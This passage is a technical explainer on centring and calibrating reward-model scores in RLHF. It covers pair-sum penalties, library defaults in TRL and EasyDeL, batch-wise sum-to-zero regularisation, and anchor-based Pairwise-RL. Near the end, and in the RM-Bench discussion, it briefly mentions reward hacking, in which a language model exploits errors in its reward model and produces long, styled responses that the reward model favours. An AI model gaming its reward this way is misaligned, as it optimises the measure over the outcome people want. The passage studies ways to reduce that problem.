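In the earlier ensemble example, one reward model scored two completions 2.0 and 1.0, and another scored them 0.5 and 0.9. Centring each pair gives 0.5 and −0.5 for the first model, and −0.2 and 0.2 for the second. The minimum score is −0.2 for the first completion and −0.5 for the second, so the first wins. Adding 10 to the second model's original scores no longer affects the result.

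However, the penalty does not equalise the scales. If one member's score differences are ten times as large as another's, centring both leaves that ratio unchanged. The penalty also does not stop the scale from growing on separable data, because scores of 50 and −50 still sum to zero.

### Good and bad pairs with the same scores

In the four-completion example, the two scores for each prompt differ by 1.695. The penalty therefore moves the scores in both pairs to 0.85 and −0.85, whose sigmoids are 0.70 and 0.30. The better completion of prompt A gets the same score as the better completion of prompt B, even though annotators would accept the first 10% of the time and the second 98% of the time.

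The preference probability remains correct at 0.845, whereas the full Eurus loss raised it to 0.92. But when the sigmoids of single scores are read as acceptance probabilities, their average log loss is 0.75. That is far better than the 2.89 for the arbitrary offsets, but worse than the 0.69 for always predicting 0.50. The ECE of these sigmoids is 0.16, because annotators accept 54% of the completions given a probability of 0.70 and 46% of those given 0.30.

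Swapping the chosen and rejected labels does not change r_c + r_r, so a developer could compute the penalty even on pairs that nobody had compared. The penalty therefore contains no information from annotators about which pairs are good and which are bad, however many comparisons they make.

The penalty pushes the network towards subtracting each prompt's mean score, so it may also remove the useful information that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found in the offsets of public reward models. How much of that information remains depends on η, how long training lasts and how easily the network can cancel each pair's average.

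### Several responses to one prompt

Many data sets contain more than two responses per prompt, and then the penalty usually does have a cost. If training uses every pair among n responses with scores r_1 to r_n, the penalties for one prompt add up to

η · [(n − 2) · Σ r_i² + (Σ r_i)²].

With two responses, the first term is zero. With three or more, the total is zero only if every score is zero. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 average zero, but their pair sums are 1, 0 and −1, so the penalty is 2η. With four responses and all six pairs, the first term is twice the sum of the squared scores.

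The penalty then fixes the level of the scores and also shrinks the differences between them. A developer who only wants to centre the scores could instead penalise the square of each prompt's mean score.

### A penalty on the size of each score

A penalty on η(r_c² + r_r²) has this shrinking effect even with a single pair, because

r_c² + r_r² = ½(r_c + r_r)² + ½(r_c − r_r)².

The first part centres the pair and the second discourages a large difference. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first response and Δ the difference between its score and the other's. The expected loss is lowest when the scores are Δ/2 and −Δ/2 and

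σ(Δ) + ηΔ = p.

Without the penalty, σ(Δ) equals p. For p = 0.845, an η of 0.01 reduces the score difference from 1.695 to 1.58 and the preference probability to 0.83. An η of 0.1 reduces them to 1.05 and 0.74. If 84.5% of annotators prefer the first response, both probabilities are underconfident.

The shrinkage can help when training would otherwise make the scores too large. If every recorded choice for a type of pair favours the same response, an η of 0.01 stops the score difference from growing beyond 3.36, which gives a probability of 0.97. The penalty sets this limit regardless of how often new annotators would agree. A developer could choose η by its log loss on held-out comparisons, as with temperature scaling, but unlike temperature scaling, the penalty changes training and so could change the ranking.

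### Shifting a finished model

Developers can also leave the training loss unchanged and shift the scores after training. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, they often calculate a reward model's average score and subtract it from every score. They can take the average over any reference set, such as responses written by people. Subtracting the same number from every score preserves all rankings, including those across prompts.

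That is also its limitation. In the four-completion example, the arbitrary scores were 5.0 and 3.3 for prompt A, and −1.0 and −2.7 for prompt B. Subtracting their average of 1.15 gives 3.85 and 2.15 for prompt A, and −2.15 and −3.85 for prompt B.

| Completion | Acceptance probability | Sigmoid with the pair-sum penalty | Sigmoid after subtracting the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, better | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
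| A, worse | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B, better | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B, worse | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The average is now exactly zero, yet the sigmoids are almost exactly those that the other prompt's completions should have.

The choice of reference set also matters. Suppose a reward model had learned the true logits, and a developer used the two good completions of B as the reference. Their average logit is 3.04, so the shift would lower every score by 3.04. The predicted acceptance probability would fall from 0.98 to 0.70 for the better completion and from 0.90 to 0.30 for the worse one. A score of zero would mean "about as good as the references", and the sigmoid would convert that to a 50% chance of acceptance. To choose a constant that improves the predicted probabilities, the developer would need accept or reject labels for the references, as in Platt scaling.

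### Defaults in training libraries

Whether a reward model has centred scores can depend on the library that trained it. Hugging Face's TRL library offers the pair-sum penalty through a setting called `center_rewards_coefficient`, which corresponds to η. In both its April 2025 documentation and a copy of the newer documentation from August 2026, Hugging Face recommends a value of 0.01 but leaves the setting off by default. According to the August 2026 copy, the trainer also records the lowest, mean and highest rewards. A recorded mean near zero shows that the scores are centred overall, but it doesn't show whether they are centred for each prompt.

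EasyDeL, another open training library, turns centring on by default. *Source code for easydel.trainers.reward_trainer.reward_config* (Zare Chavoshi, 2025) sets the default coefficient to 0.1, although the usage example in the same file sets it to 0.01. For scores of 5.0 and 3.3, the penalty is about 0.69 with a coefficient of 0.01 and 6.9 with a coefficient of 0.1. The expected Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is only 0.43, so with a coefficient of 0.1, the early training of a badly centred model would mostly correct the level of its scores.

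Training on the same data with the default settings of TRL and EasyDeL can therefore produce scores with different meanings. TRL leaves each prompt's offset at whatever the network learns, whereas EasyDeL pulls it towards zero. Neither default provides an absolute scale for applying a threshold across prompts.

### One mean for the whole batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, constrain the average of a whole batch instead of each pair. Their method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), was designed to make reward models more reliable on unfamiliar prompts and responses. For a batch of B pairs, the loss is

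L = L_BT + η · m², with m = (1 / 2B) · Σ (r_c + r_r),

where L_BT is the average Bradley-Terry loss and m is the mean of all 2B scores in the batch.

This lets the mean score vary more between prompts than the pair-sum penalty does. The true logits of the four completions are −2.197, −3.892, 3.892 and 2.197, which add up to zero, so a batch of these four has zero penalty. But exchanging the pairs' scores, so that the bad completions get 3.892 and 2.197 and the good ones get −2.197 and −3.892, also gives a sum of zero and the same Bradley-Terry loss. The true logits give the correct acceptance probabilities and an average log loss of 0.21, while the exchanged scores give nearly the reverse probabilities and an average log loss of 2.89.

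Random batches add a further effect. Let a be the average of the two scores in a pair, μ the mean of a across the data, and V its variance. If the pairs in each batch are independent draws, the expected penalty is

η · (μ² + V / B).

The first part penalises a level that is wrong overall, and the second penalises differences in level between prompts. With one pair per batch, the method is the same as a pair-sum penalty with a quarter of the weight. With larger batches, it comes closer to fixing a single global constant.

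Suppose half of all prompts resemble A and half resemble B. At the true logits, the pair averages are −3.04 and 3.04, so V is 9.27 and the expected penalty in batches of 64 pairs is 0.145η. The exchanged scores have the same penalty, and scores of 0.85 and −0.85 for every pair have none. The Bradley-Terry term is the same for all three sets of scores, so at the ideal optimum the batch constraint also removes the difference between good and bad prompts. In large batches, it pushes only weakly towards that result.

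### The spread of hidden-state norms

Hong and colleagues developed the method from an argument about overfitting. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, and multiplies it by the weights W of its last layer. The score is

r = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ‖W‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths, or norms, of the two vectors and ψ is the angle between them. The network can widen a score difference through larger weights in the last layer, or through hidden states that differ more along the direction of W.

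The last layer changes little because its gradient is proportional both to the distance between the two hidden states, which is small at the start of training, and to σ(−Δ), which shrinks as the score difference grows. In repeated runs with four language models, Hong and colleagues found that ‖W‖ began near 1 and stayed there, while the distance between chosen and rejected hidden states grew on average and varied more from pair to pair. They conclude that too much spread in the hidden states' norms causes overfitting, just as large outputs make ordinary classifiers overconfident.

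The measurements are stronger evidence for the growth in distance than for a special role for norms. Two hidden states of equal length can be far apart if they point in different directions. Norms are never negative, so only the angle determines whether a score is positive or negative. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the plotted norms lie between about 90.7 and 92.8. At a norm of 92 and a score of 3, changing the norm by 2% without changing the angle changes the score by only 0.06.

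Hong and colleagues also explain the penalty with the wrong gradient. They give it as r/B for one score, which would push extreme scores hardest, but that is the gradient of a penalty on the average squared score. The gradient of their actual loss is m/B for every score in the batch, large or small.

For example, if one pair has scores of 12 and −12 and another has 1 and −1, the mean of all four is zero, so the batch penalty has no effect. The printed gradient, however, would strongly shrink the first pair's scores. If all four scores were 4 points higher, at 16, −8, 5 and 3, the batch penalty would push them all down equally, moving the −8 further from zero.

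The method narrowed the spread of hidden-state norms in the experiments. The variance term may be one reason, because keeping the average scores of random batches near zero requires pairs to have similar mean scores. This term does not directly limit score differences within pairs, which determine the preference probabilities. Comparing the method with a penalty on squared scores would help test whether the variance term explains the narrowing.

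### Four tests of generalisation

To test robustness, Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as a substitute for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 language models, and then measured how well each one reproduced ArmoRM's preferences in four settings:

- the same prompts, with responses from the same 17 language models
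- new prompts, with responses from those 17 models
- the same prompts, with responses from four other language models
- new prompts, with responses from the four other models

The first setting uses ordinary accuracy. The other three use Kendall's τ, which is the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as ArmoRM minus the share it puts in the opposite order. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.6 means the reward model agrees with ArmoRM on 80% of the pairs.

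The comparison included the plain Bradley-Terry loss and three alternatives. A hinge loss stops widening a score difference once it exceeds a set margin. A normalised loss divides the difference by √(r_c² + r_r²), which limits the sigmoid's input to √2 and the resulting probability to about 0.80. The third alternative, the Eurus loss, pushes chosen scores up and rejected scores down even when their difference is already large, so Hong and colleagues expected it to make overfitting worse.

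They report that batch centring generalised better than these alternatives in all four settings. The tests used both Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so the benefit does not depend on one model family. Agreement with ArmoRM tended to be lower when the responses came from new language models than when only the prompts were new. Reinforcement learning causes the same kind of change, because it moves the language model's responses away from those in the preference data.

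All these measurements depend only on the order of responses, so they do not test calibration. Using ArmoRM as the substitute judge also makes calibration hard to test. If its scores alone determine each label, repeating a comparison always gives the same answer, and the true preference probability is 0 or 1.

### RM-Bench and reinforcement learning

For a larger test, Hong and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on the Skywork preference collection and evaluated them on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy cases, and the incorrect response does in the hard cases.

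Batch centring raised accuracy on the hard cases by more than 5% but lowered it on the easy ones, and the overall result barely changed. A reward model that came to rely less on style would produce this pattern. If the model adds a bonus for long, formatted responses to its estimate of correctness, reducing that bonus corrects some hard cases, where the bonus favours the wrong response, and loses some easy ones, where it favours the right response. This can happen even if the model has not become better at recognising correctness.

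The reinforcement learning results fit this reading. Hong and colleagues used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, as Wang and colleagues did with REINFORCE. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 3-billion-parameter reward models, and the reward model trained with batch centring led to responses that agreed better with ArmoRM's preferences. With the 8-billion-parameter reward models, centring raised the win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 7% and shortened the responses by 40%.

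The responses were shorter and won more often, which is good evidence that the reward model had become harder to exploit. But RLOO cancels any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so a better zero point cannot explain the gain. The constraint must have changed either the ranking of responses to the same prompt or the size of the score differences between them. The main experiments do not compare predicted preference probabilities with observed frequencies, so any improvement in calibration remains a hypothesis.

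### Keeping the reward relative

Developers can redesign reinforcement learning to work without absolute scores instead of trying to improve those scores. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, Pairwise-RL. Each prompt has a fixed response y*, called the anchor, and the reward for the language model's response y is the probability that y beats y*.

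With an ordinary reward model, this reward is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y*)), so the offset cancels. In the four-completion example, if the worse completion of each prompt is the anchor, the better completion gets a reward of 0.845 and the worse one gets 0.50 for both A and B, despite the arbitrary offsets. Applying the sigmoid to single scores gave prompt B a signal seven times as strong as prompt A's.

Xu and colleagues replace the ordinary reward model with a language model that reads both responses together and answers whether one is better. Training on 261,760 human comparisons teaches it to predict "yes" or "no". Since the order of the responses can bias the answer, every comparison appears in both orders, and a second term penalises the squared difference between the two predictions, with a weight of 0.1. During reinforcement learning, the reward averages both orders:

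reward = ½ · [P("yes", with y first) + P("no", with y* first)].

If the two responses are identical, the two inputs are the same. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" then add up to 1, ignoring any probability on other words, so the reward is 0.50.

On comparisons similar to the training data, this reward model was 69.5% accurate, compared with 65.8% for one that scored each response separately. On a second set with different prompts, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%. On RewardBench, the two did about equally well. Reading both responses together may therefore help with difficult comparisons.

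### Results with a relative reward

Xu and colleagues compared Pairwise-RL with ordinary PPO on a 70-billion-parameter language model from ByteDance. On their internal tests, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall and PPO scored 50.9. The largest gains were in language-processing tasks, long texts and reasoning, while science and mathematics scores fell slightly.

The average score on eight public tests rose from 71.2 to 72.3, with six scores improving and two declining. The gains included 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules, 3.0 on the science questions of GPQA, and 2.4 on instruction following in IFEval. The programming score on LiveCodeBench fell by 1.5 points.

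These runs differed in both the reward model and how its output was turned into a reward. Xu and colleagues do not report a run that keeps the ordinary reward model but uses σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y*)), so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from cancelling the offset.

They suggest that the sigmoid also reduces reward hacking, in which a language model exploits errors in its reward model. Once a response clearly beats the anchor, improving it further barely raises the reward. The sigmoid's slope at a score difference of 4 is about one fourteenth of its slope at zero. But the sigmoid is also flat when a response is much worse than the anchor, so the language model learns little from small improvements to poor responses.

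This makes the scale of the scores matter again. If training had tripled every score difference, the better completion in the example would beat the anchor with a probability of 0.994 instead of 0.845. Its advantage over the anchor would rise from 0.345 to 0.494, and further improvements would add almost nothing to the reward. Pairwise-RL removes the need for calibrated acceptance probabilities, but it uses preference probabilities directly as rewards, so it depends more on their calibration than a method that only ranks responses. Xu and colleagues say they aim to improve score calibration but do not report calibration error.

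### An offset in the learned baseline

In Pairwise-RL, the value (the expected reward that PPO estimates and subtracts) depends on the anchor, which the language model is not given when it writes its response. Xu and colleagues tried two value models. One took the prompt, the response and the anchor as input. The other took only the prompt and the response, and learned from an ordinary reward model they had trained to imitate the pairwise one.

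Letting the value model read the anchor worked better on five of six groups of tests and raised the average from 39.7 to 41.8. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to imitation errors, since a model that scores responses separately has to predict a comparison that its teacher made while seeing both.

The free offset may be another cause. They trained the imitating reward model on

(reward − (r(x, y) − r(x, y*)))²,

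which leaves the offset free. The value model then learned from the single scores, including their offsets, while the language model's reward contained no such offset. Subtracting the value could therefore make all responses to one prompt look too good and all responses to another look too bad.

The loss also has an inconsistent zero point. Identical responses have a pairwise reward of 0.50, but the difference between their scores is always zero. Subtracting 0.50 from the target would correct this, but it would not determine C(x).

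### Choosing the anchor

Xu and colleagues choose the anchor by sampling several responses from the language model before reinforcement learning and keeping the one that an ordinary reward model scores highest. They call the anchor the "ground truth", although it is usually not a verified answer.

On a smaller language model, using the best of five responses as the anchor gave an overall score of 40.7. The score rose to 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the ordinary reward model, which do more harm as it chooses among more responses. Using a single random response as the anchor gave only 39.2, less than the 40.1 for the worst of five. They attribute this to the random response's quality varying across prompts, which changes what a given reward means from one prompt to the next. Most of these differences are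 around a point or less, so the exact order may be partly due to chance.

Because anchors vary in quality, a 70% chance of beating the anchor may describe an excellent response to one prompt and a poor response to another. In the model by Rho and Lee, the reward becomes an acceptance probability if the anchor is exactly as attractive as rejecting every response. If the anchor's logit were zero, the rewards would be 0.10 and 0.02 for the two completions of A, and 0.98 and 0.90 for those of B. But someone would have to judge individual responses to find such an anchor for each prompt.
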